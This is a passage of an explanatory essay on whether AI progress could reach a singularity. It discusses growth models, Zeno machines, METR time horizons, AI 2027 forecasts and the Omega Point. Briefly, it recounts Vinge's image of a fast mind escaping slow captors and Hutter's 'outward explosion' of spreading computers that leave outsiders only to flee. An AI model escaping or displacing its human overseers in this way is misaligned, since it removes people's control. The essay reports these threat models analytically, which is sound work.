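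Solomonoff did not expect growth to become infinite, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. The doubtful assumption in this case was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. But he thought hundredfold growth was very likely, and compared its effect to receiving a century of discoveries, from relativity to the digital computer, in one year. This would still be ordinary science, done faster. His equations describe how much research gets done, and would be the same even if no researcher ever became more intelligent than a person.

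### Hanson's self-improving engineer

Both arguments also assume that improvements never get harder to find. Hanson made the assumption explicit by describing an engineer, such as a mind running on a computer, that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. Suppose that intelligence multiplies productivity and that the task always stays equally hard. The time for each gain is then inversely proportional to the engineer's intelligence. If the first gain takes a month, the total is

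1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months.

After 100 months, the engineer is about 101 times as intelligent as at the start, and in the last month its intelligence becomes infinite. Because intelligence affects the calculation only by multiplying productivity, an engineer that became 1% faster each time would reach infinite speed on the same date.

Hanson objected that anyone looking for improvements starts with the easy ones, so later gains get harder. How much this matters depends on how quickly the difficulty rises. In the table, each gain raises the engineer's intelligence by 1% and makes the next gain harder by a fixed percentage. Seventy gains double the engineer's intelligence.

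| Rise in difficulty per gain | First 70 gains | Next 70 gains | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 months | 25 months | 101 months |
| 0.5% | 59 months | 42 months | 202 months |
| 1% | 70 months | 70 months | never |
| 2% | 100 months | 200 months | never |

If difficulty rises by 1% per gain, it exactly cancels the rise in ability, and growth is exponential. If it rises by 2%, growth is linear, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The same threshold applies to Solomonoff's model. If each doubling of computing per dollar made the next doubling take twice as much research, his community would grow exponentially and never become infinite.

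To show that difficulty does rise, Hanson pointed out that schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. His most relevant example is computer hardware. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the design tasks had become harder too. This suggests that difficulty had risen at least as fast as ability, as in the last two rows of the table. The balance could still change if machines took over all the research, since the engineers' tools had sped up only part of their work.

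### What the extra computing speeds up

Even if computing speed grew without limit, the effect on intelligence would depend on how the extra computing was used. Hutter considers an agent that interacts with an environment, and asks what happens when the agent, the environment or both speed up. He also considers using the extra computing to add more agents.

| Use of the extra computing | Effect on each decision |
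|---|---|
| Speed up agent and environment equally | The same decision, sooner |
| Speed up only the environment | More information, less thought |
| Speed up only the agent | More thought, less information |
| Add more agents | No change for any one agent |

Speeding up an agent and its environment equally changes only the pace. For the agent, speeding up only the environment is the same as slowing the agent down. Hutter compares a slow environment to very slow colleagues. If they answered faster, you would get more done and could make decisions with more information. At the extreme, an agent would have instant access to all information. This would probably improve its decisions, but limited computing power would still restrict how much of that information it could search.

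Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think about each observation, so Hutter expects it to make better decisions. He suspects that this improvement also has a limit, though he is less sure, because there may be only so much that anyone can work out from limited information. The limit depends on the task. With unlimited time to think between moves, an agent could play perfect chess, because the rules and the position contain all the information it needs. In Legg and Hutter's game of guessing the number of heads from two fair coins, the same agent would still be right only half the time.

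Faster thinking would help most research less than it helps in chess, but more than it helps in predicting coin tosses. Suppose a medical project takes three years of thought and two years of watching patients. If the researchers thought infinitely fast, the project would still take two years, which is only two and a half times as fast. Yudkowsky's series speeds up only the researchers' thinking, so it works best for research that needs no waiting, such as mathematics or some kinds of programming.

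Adding agents doesn't give each one more computing power, so Hutter concludes that each agent's intelligence stays bounded, even with better algorithms. The group might do better. A larger society can produce more inventions per year, and an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant. But it isn't obvious that this continues however large the group gets, and Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

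Solomonoff was more hopeful about size, and argued in a note added to his paper that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive. His reason was that scientists communicate through speech, which carries very little information, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in detail. Economists usually assume the opposite about groups, as in the equation for ideas, where λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers produces only 52% more research. If the same researchers worked twice as fast and never had to wait, they would produce 100% more. Many researchers and one very fast researcher can therefore produce different amounts of research, even if they use the same amount of computing.

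### The fast-thinking dog

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better than ours, not just faster. To show that weak superhumanity could still be dangerous, he asks the reader to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would probably find a way to escape within a few years of their own time, which would be a couple of minutes to the captors.

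Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours. It is hard to believe that the dog would understand algebra even after a year at that speed. Hutter also writes that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, even if nobody can say exactly why.

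Infinite speed alone isn't enough for infinite intelligence, partly because memory is limited. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it runs without randomness or new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps and then repeat itself forever. A ten-bit machine therefore does nothing new after 1,024 steps, and running it infinitely fast only makes it repeat itself sooner. The limit for anything like a brain would be astronomically high but still finite. Vinge thought minds would become repetitive much earlier. He wrote that a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A mind running at a million times normal speed would reach that point in a day or two.

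The dog example is weaker evidence about machines that start at the human level, the starting point used by the subscriber who answered Hanson. Unlike dogs, people can write things down, build larger memories and study how minds work. A fast machine with the same abilities might use its extra time to design a more intelligent successor. Speed would then lead to intelligence, but only if better designs exist and a human-level mind can find them given enough time. If a dog can't reach human insight in any amount of time, people may face a similar barrier above their own level. Neither the halving series nor Solomonoff's equations can rule that out, since they contain no measure of intelligence.

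### Machines that complete infinitely many steps

An infinitely fast computer, unlike one that is merely very fast, can complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. For example, a computer that takes half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on would complete infinitely many steps in one second. This is called a Zeno machine, and Hutter cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl's 1927 work for the idea. Hutter notes that some physical theories, taken in isolation, would allow such a computation, but modern physics as a whole poses severe barriers to it.

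A Zeno machine could settle questions that no ordinary computer can. Suppose a program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. If an ordinary computer is still running the program after a trillion numbers, it might stop at the next one. A Zeno machine checks every even number within one second. If it marks its memory when it finds such a number, anyone can look for the mark afterwards and know whether one exists.

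The same method lets a Zeno machine determine, by the end of its second, whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer, however fast, can answer this question, known as the halting problem, for every program.

The new ability appears only at the end, because at every earlier moment the machine has taken finitely many steps, which a slower computer could also take given more time. The machine needs unlimited memory, or it would soon start to repeat itself. Its answer also has to settle on a value, because a bit that a program switches between 0 and 1 at every step has no definite value after infinitely many steps.

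Infinite speed does not guarantee infinitely many steps either. A computer whose speed is 1/√(1 − t) becomes infinitely fast at t = 1, but by then it has done only as much work as a computer with a constant speed of 1 does in two units of time. Yudkowsky's series does produce infinitely many steps, because it has infinitely many rounds and each contains two years of work. His researchers would therefore have time to do what a Zeno machine does, if they also had the memory.

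An infinitely fast computer could do very well by Hutter's measure of intelligence. It could run every program up to a certain length and record the shortest one that produces the given data. This would give it the data's Kolmogorov complexity, whose incomputability prevents AIXI from running on an ordinary computer. Hutter writes that with infinite computing power, AIXI can make optimal decisions in arbitrary situations.

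Most programs would gain less from infinite speed. Many AI algorithms give better answers when they have more time, and some find the best possible answer to simple search or planning problems given unlimited time. But Hutter notes that on complex learning problems they usually stop improving before they reach the best answer. So infinite speed makes a machine as intelligent as possible only if it runs the right program. Even then, its universal intelligence is below 1, so only a definition based on ranking would count this as an intelligence singularity.

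A Zeno machine could not answer every question either. An argument like Turing's shows that no Zeno machine can correctly predict the output of every Zeno machine. A Zeno machine would also be no better than anyone else at guessing fair coin tosses.

### Efficiency explosions

Recent models of AI research, such as the efficiency explosion of Davidson and colleagues, have mostly followed Solomonoff's approach. Ord sees an advantage in modelling efficiency because it doesn't require a measure of intelligence, but he considers the lack of a model of intelligence itself an important gap.

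Ord describes another example from 2025, by Eth and Davidson, in which AI systems shorten their own training. Each generation trains and runs faster than the last, so the next one arrives sooner. If the first generation takes six months and each later one is 5% faster, infinitely many generations would take ten and a half years in total, after which there would be an unlimited amount of AI labour. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that such improvements could continue forever. If no generation could take less than a week, then after about ten years speed would grow exponentially, at 5% a week.

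Ord suggests that a model of efficiency could serve as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on their intelligence, and the fastest route would presumably combine the two. Yudkowsky (1998) defended the halving series in a similar way in a mailing-list reply. He had called it pessimistic because it left out other technologies and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. He considered it an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever.

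This defence is a reasonable argument that progress could become very fast. It doesn't help show that intelligence could become infinite, because it puts a lower bound on the amount of labour, not on the intelligence of the labourers.

Ord gives a practical reason to distinguish computing speed from intelligence. Much recent progress in AI has come from training systems on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. More computing power allows more of this training. But performance might level off, however much computing power is available, on work whose quality is hard to check automatically, such as judging which research question is worth asking. AI systems could then supply unlimited labour and still be worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

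## AI time horizons that reach infinity

The best-known measure of recent AI progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes these horizons, and some forecasters extend them along curves that reach infinity. An infinite horizon would satisfy Hutter's definition of a singularity, but the measure mostly covers work that a computer can check, so the model might still be worse than people at many kinds of thinking.

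### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

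An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. If h is the time horizon and t is the human time for a task, the odds of success on this curve are

(h/t)^b,

where b is a constant that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so the model succeeds half the time.

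OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures tdo (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points make b about 0.8 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
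| 40 hours | 9% |

METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one.

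### Shorter doubling times

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks because its previous set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

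The doubling time for AI time horizons has shortened. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days.

The fall in doubling time looks like the start of a curve that reaches infinity, but a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one would also cause it. Changes in measurement explain part of the fall. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the measured trend became faster, and METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that comparison leaves out every model released since.

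### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and that each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

3.6 + 3.24 + 2.916 + … = 3.6/0.1 = 36 months.

The horizon would become infinite in November 2029, three years after the starting date of November 2026. It would take 6 years if each doubling took only 5% less time than the one before, and 30 years if each took 1% less. In the table, the starting horizon is 27 hours and a year is 2,000 working hours.

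| Horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 5% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 22 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| A 40-year career | 42 months | 32 months | 25 months |
| A million working years | 94 months | 53 months | 34 months |
| Infinite | never | 72 months | 36 months |

The 10% curve is Moravec's equation with an exponent of about 1.15. After one year, it gives a horizon of about 390 hours, compared with 270 hours for the exponential. Observers would have to tell from a difference of less than 50% whether the horizon will become infinite two years later or never.

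The starting horizon does not affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite. A model with a starting horizon of 27 seconds would also reach an infinite horizon after 36 months if its doublings took the same times. Some errors in measuring horizons therefore have less effect on the forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, if METR tested stronger people on the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

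Time horizons also avoid an obstacle that applies to most measures of capability. Under Ord's theorem, a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero, but the theorem assumes that each round adds only a finite amount. A time horizon can jump from a finite value to infinity with the release of a single model, if that model succeeds more than half the time on tasks of every length.

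### Why long tasks might stop getting harder

Each doubling of an AI's time horizon may take less time than the last, partly because a two-year project may need much the same skills as a one-year project. Both require planning, keeping track of earlier decisions and noticing mistakes. If the skills are much the same, a model that could manage one year would need only a little more ability to manage two.

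Suppose, for example, that a task of t hours has a difficulty of 10t/(t + 100), and that a model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Difficulty approaches 10 as tasks get longer but never reaches it. A model with an ability of 5 has a horizon of 100 hours. At an ability of 9 the horizon is 900 hours, at 9.9 it is 9,900 hours, and at 10 it is infinite. If ability rises by one point a year, it keeps rising at the same rate past 10, so the infinite horizon in this example is a coordinate singularity.

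The evidence on whether difficulty levels off is mixed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, including for the longest tasks in the data, difficulty rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in length.

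### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project for the next few years of AI, projected that time horizons would grow super-exponentially, with the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. One commenter on LessWrong called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against this projection, since a later model would have had to improve on it almost tenfold within months.

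The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their group's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. That supports the commenter's doubts about the pace, but it doesn't settle whether doubling times are shrinking. At three-quarters speed, the 10% curve would still reach infinity, after 48 months instead of 36.

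The group's later AI Futures Model uses time horizons to help predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. The model first estimates how much the Automated Coder needs of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. If time horizons grow super-exponentially with effective compute, they reach infinity at a finite amount of it, but if they grow exponentially, they never do.

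That difference matters because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers. If none does, an exponential trend in horizons would never lead to an Automated Coder, and an infinite horizon would mark its arrival. The group's forecasts include more capable systems after that, up to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything.

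Kokotajlo chose a finite threshold, the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut it from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If horizons grow exponentially with his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

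Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede that people disagree strongly about how super-exponential the horizon trend should be, which leads to vastly different predictions. By August 2026, they preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version with Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift is now 2 and the amount above 1 doubles every five months, so uplift reaches the required 20 in about 21 months, in May 2028. This forecast has a finite target, so it depends much less on whether the curve becomes infinite. The full model gave similar dates whether they based it on uplift, company revenue or time horizons.

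The model soon proved wrong in the other direction, underestimating how much AI would speed up AI progress. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Neither the speedup nor this new forecast requires an infinite time horizon.

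### Benchmark tasks and real work

Another objection is that the estimated horizons are much longer than those seen in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's measurements were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The *AI 2027* projections were more than 110 times as long as either.

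If the horizon on real work were always one thirty-third of METR's, practical milestones would come about five doublings later, or 18 months at the current rate, but both horizons would become infinite at the same moment. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap has been growing. Between June and October 2026, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the projections. If the gap kept growing without limit, the horizon on benchmark tasks could become infinite while the horizon on real work stayed finite.

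METR also warns against treating its tasks as typical work. The people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but at different levels.

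### An infinite horizon as perfect reliability

Ord compares time horizons with mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. In the simplest case, a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task. If it gets through each hour with probability r, its chance of completing a t-hour task is r^t, and its 50% time horizon is log(½)/log(r) hours.

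| Chance of getting through each hour | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 97.5% | 27 hours |
| 99% | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

On this simple model, going from the March 2025 horizon to the November 2026 one means raising hourly reliability from 50% to 97.5%. Another 2.5 percentage points would turn that 27-hour horizon into an infinite one. Those points could be the hardest to gain, but they are still a finite improvement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, also attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

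Real models don't follow this pattern exactly. If the chance of failure were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So some of its failures were on tasks it couldn't do at all, and greater care wouldn't fix those failures.

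An infinite horizon doesn't strictly require perfect reliability. If a model succeeded on 60% of tasks at every length, its 50% horizon would be infinite, but it would have no 80% horizon. METR's formula doesn't allow such a flat success rate as long as b stays above zero, because the odds of success, (h/t)^b, become infinite at every length when h does. Under that formula, Ord is right that an infinite horizon means perfect performance on the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they are.

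Measurements couldn't directly establish that an AI's time horizon was infinite. To time two people on each of fifty tasks, METR would need 3,200 hours of skilled work if each task took 32 hours, and a hundred working years if each took a year. No single person could finish a task that took longer than a working lifetime. If a model passed every task in a finite set, there would be no task length at which its success rate fell to 50%. An unrestricted fit would then put its horizon at infinity, but only because the tasks had become too easy.

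Ord thinks the problem would remain even if METR had endless tasks and immortal people to test them on. A model with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity, need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or be unable to keep learning from experience. Other AI systems could also be much better at the skills the benchmark tests, solving harder problems with much less computing power.

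METR has begun to test some kinds of judgement that its time horizons don't measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses may not last. However, a model could reach an infinite time horizon while it still has them, and could also overcome them with no change in its horizon.

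Ord considers most of the infinities in models of AI progress absurd or physically impossible, but not an infinite time horizon. He doubts, however, that it would set off the rapid feedback of an intelligence explosion, because a horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how fast it works. A model that never failed at a year-long project could still need months to train its successor.

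## Whether either kind of singularity implies the other

An AI model with an infinite time horizon would meet Hutter's definition of a singularity without being infinitely intelligent. Inferring either kind of singularity from the other therefore requires extra premises.

### From infinite change to infinite intelligence

Someone who infers infinite intelligence from infinite change might argue as follows.

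1. An observable quantity changes infinitely before a fixed date.
2. Only unbounded intelligence could drive such a change.
3. Therefore intelligence becomes infinite by that date.

The second premise does not always hold. In the 1960 population forecast, growth speeds up because there are more people to cooperate, even if they are no more intelligent than earlier people. An infinite time horizon requires perfect reliability on one kind of task, which is a finite improvement.

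Infinite change in finite time does not imply infinite intelligence, because Newton's law of gravity allows such change in a system without minds. Saari and Xia (1995) describe how this was discovered in *Off to Infinity in Finite Time*. In 1895 the mathematician Paul Painlevé asked whether bodies that attract one another could reach a singularity without colliding. Hugo von Zeipel proved in 1908 that they could do so only by moving infinitely far apart in finite time. Xia later proved that five bodies can do this.

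In Xia's arrangement, two pairs of bodies orbit far apart, and a fifth body travels back and forth along the line between them. It passes through a pair just as the pair's two members are closest together, and their combined pull sends it back the way it came, while the pair recoils in the opposite direction. The same thing then happens at the other pair. The trips become quick enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, while the pairs recede to infinity. The energy comes from the members of each pair, which pass closer and closer to each other.

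Real planets would collide and can't exceed the speed of light. Even for points with no size, randomly chosen starting positions and speeds have zero chance of producing this motion. But the motion obeys Newton's law exactly, and distance is an observable quantity, so infinite change doesn't logically require intelligence.

The argument would still fail if it were limited to technology, where growth depends on new designs, because more designs don't necessarily require better designers. In the efficiency explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe, the number of AI researchers becomes infinite while each one stays as intelligent as before. Even if designers did have to keep improving, their intelligence could approach a ceiling while its effects grew without limit, just as the mean time between failures grows without limit as reliability approaches 100%. If we defined intelligence as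 whatever causes large changes, the premise would be true, but Xia's five bodies would then count as infinitely intelligent.

### From infinite intelligence to infinite change

The argument in the other direction has more steps.

1. Intelligence becomes infinite by a fixed date.
2. Intelligence acts on the world without delay, so some other quantity becomes infinite by the same date.
3. Someone can measure that quantity.
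4. Therefore an observable quantity changes infinitely in finite time.

A mind can't affect the whole universe instantly, because its effects can't spread faster than light. Sandberg notes that the space anyone can reach in a time t has a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. This volume is finite for any finite t. If a mind on Earth became infinitely intelligent today, it would need more than four years to affect the nearest star beyond the Sun.

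The same limit applies to what Hutter calls an outward explosion, in which more and more matter becomes computers of a fixed efficiency. Outsiders lose the competition for resources and can only flee, until the computers spread too fast for anyone to escape. The explosion ends when the computers have used up all the matter within reach. It threatens outsiders more than any other kind of explosion, but it meets neither definition, because the computers increase in number without improving, and the speed of light keeps their number finite.

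Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, doubted that outsiders would lose their place so soon. Farmers displaced foragers quickly relative to the farming economy's doubling time. But industry needed less land, and farming can continue alongside it through many doublings of the industrial economy. Chalmers thought an outward explosion might bring at least a brief period of contact with outsiders, or else "sudden death".

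If we define an intelligence singularity by ranking alone, the number of improvements becomes infinite regardless of what happens outside the computers. No single program can surpass every attainable level, so the singularity would take infinitely many programs, all built before a fixed date. On a numerical scale, a single new program could jump to an infinite score, such as an infinite time horizon, but then the score itself would have changed by an infinite amount.

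This reasoning relies on Hutter's assumption that a computer could simulate everything in nature. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord has argued that ordinary computers could never create a machine of a more powerful type. Chalmers replied that they might, if nature contains processes that no program can imitate but that an AI can observe and manipulate. Such a machine might match AIXI in a single step and so surpass every program, but its universal intelligence would have risen by less than 1 and nothing countable would have become infinite.

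Apart from that exotic case, an intelligence singularity also involves an infinite change, whether or not anyone could observe it.

### What outsiders could measure

In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into better and better computers, until it becomes what Hutter calls computronium, the best computer that physics allows. Robots in factories build each generation from the insiders' blueprints, while outsiders see matter being transformed on a huge scale but can't follow what is happening. Insiders might slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information. If outsiders extended their brains with computers, only the artificial part could keep growing, and the biological part would eventually be superfluous.

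Hutter suspects that the inside world would look more and more like noise. Its inhabitants would have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look random because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. For example, a short instruction can replace a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1.

In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore derived a similar result for radio and light. With a fixed supply of energy, the signal that carries the most information has the same spectrum as black-body radiation, the natural glow of a warm object. A one-watt signal could carry up to 1.6 × 10²¹ bits a second between a transmitter and a receiver of one square metre each, placed a metre apart. By their formula, someone without the code could not distinguish this signal from the glow of an object at about −187 °C.

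Real signals would probably be easier to recognise. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) points out that an efficient sender would avoid frequencies that travel poorly between the stars. This would leave sharp edges in the signal's spectrum, whereas the spectrum of a natural source fades gradually.

The result also applies only to messages, and outsiders could measure other things. Hutter expects them to track broad statistical or thermodynamic properties, from which they might foresee a physical singularity. They might observe a quantity growing toward infinity without connecting it to intelligence. The process might then look to them like a physical event rather than a social one, similar to a black hole seen from a safe distance.

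Outsiders might lose their understanding gradually. Hanson noted on Overcoming Bias that faster change inside farming and industrial societies made them harder for outsiders to understand, but at no sharp point did understanding become impossible. Hutter also allows that outsiders could follow slow-motion recordings if intelligence has an upper limit and people are already close to it, though he thinks this unlikely.

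No instrument could follow the process all the way to infinity. A counter that registers up to a million new programs a second would start missing some shortly before the end, and a counter a thousand times faster would fail a little later. The same is true for every quantity that goes to infinity, including population, so nothing could meet the definition of a singularity if "observable" meant that one instrument must read every value. It is more useful to call a quantity observable if, for each finite level, some instrument could detect that level. The number of programs is then observable, and an intelligence singularity reached through successive programs implies a singularity.

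### Finite time on whose clock

Hutter's definition of a singularity doesn't specify whose clock measures the finite time. Suppose a simulated world and everyone in it run at 1/(1 − t) times normal speed, where t is the number of years that have passed on an outsider's clock. Their speed becomes infinite after one year on that clock. By time t, the insiders have lived through ln(1/(1 − t)) years, which also goes to infinity, but much more slowly.

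| Time left on the outsider's clock | Years insiders have lived | How much slower the outside world looks |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.5 | 12 times |
| One day | 5.9 | 365 times |
| One hour | 9.1 | about 8,800 times |
| One second | 17.3 | about 32 million times |

The only change insiders can notice is that the outside world slows towards a halt. If it held the pace they see at any moment, the outsider's year would end after exactly one more year of insiders' time. But it keeps slowing, and insiders never reach the end of that year.

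On the insiders' clock, their speed relative to the outside world grows by a factor of about 2.7 every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. So the same process is a singularity on the outsider's clock but not on the insiders'. Hutter seems to have the outsider's clock in mind, since he writes that an infinite future would fit into "finite real time". But the outsider can't keep up with events, while insiders could count every step if they had infinite time on their own clock.

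Hutter compares this with an astronaut falling into a black hole. Her journey takes a finite time by her own clock, but a distant observer sees her slow down as she approaches the horizon and take infinitely long to disappear behind it. The accelerated world is the reverse, because its participants have infinite time while the observer waits a finite time.

### The Omega Point

The same beings can also have both clocks. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, predicts that the universe will stop expanding, collapse and end in a single point, which he calls the Omega Point. Ordinary clocks would measure a finite time until then. But living things would steer the collapse so that light could travel around the shrinking universe, first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times before the end.

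Tipler argues that the best clock near the end of the universe is "experiential time", the number of experiences that life has, which would be infinite. Gravity would supply the energy for these experiences. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity while its total energy stays at zero, so the energy available to life grows without limit.

In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, Tipler writes that stored information would also grow to infinity. On an ordinary clock, this would be a singularity, but it might not be an intelligence singularity, because a mind can store more and more information without thinking any better. Chalmers noticed a similar gap in Tipler's argument that physics requires a singularity of the kind Chalmers discusses. Tipler had not ruled out that an AI at or below the human level could do the steering.

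Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and he names the Omega Point as a possible exception. He observes that life would not reach it in finite subjective time and that there would be no "after". Nobody could therefore look back and confirm that anything had become infinite.

The theory requires a universe that collapses, but the standard view is that ours will expand forever. Tipler accepted that the expansion is accelerating, but predicted that our descendants would stop the acceleration by converting matter into energy. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports new evidence from a survey of millions of galaxies that the acceleration is weakening by itself, which raises a remote possibility of collapse. The cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the survey team has misinterpreted the evidence.

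*The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) describes one model that fits such data, in which the collapse begins about 11 billion years from now and ends about 20 billion years from now. But the model leaves out the curvature of space that Tipler's universe needs. Even if the universe did collapse, life would have to survive and steer the collapse to have infinite experience.

### Whether intelligence is an observable quantity

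If intelligence is an observable quantity, every intelligence singularity is also a singularity, because intelligence is the quantity that becomes infinite. If intelligence isn't observable, the two definitions are separate, and any link between them has to come from something else, such as the number of improvements.

Hutter's list of terms distinguishes "numerical intelligence", a measure such as an IQ score, from "real" intelligence, which is whatever people would intuitively call intelligence. His definition of an intelligence singularity leaves open which of the two he means. A test score is observable, so infinite numerical intelligence would be a singularity, but real intelligence may not be observable.

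IQ couldn't measure infinite intelligence, because it ranks people against one another. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the highest-ranked of 8.3 billion people would score about 195. A machine that outperformed everyone would have no one above it to be compared with. The universal intelligence measure also applies to machines, but no program can compute it exactly and its value can't exceed 1. Contests between machines are more promising, provided that no machine could reach a perfect solution to the tasks. Outsiders could read the results without understanding how the machines had won.

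Hutter compares his question about an explosion that nobody perceives to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. But under his definition of a singularity, the quantity must be observable, even if nobody has observed it. A microphone could have recorded the falling tree, and a test could reveal a rise in intelligence that nobody had noticed.

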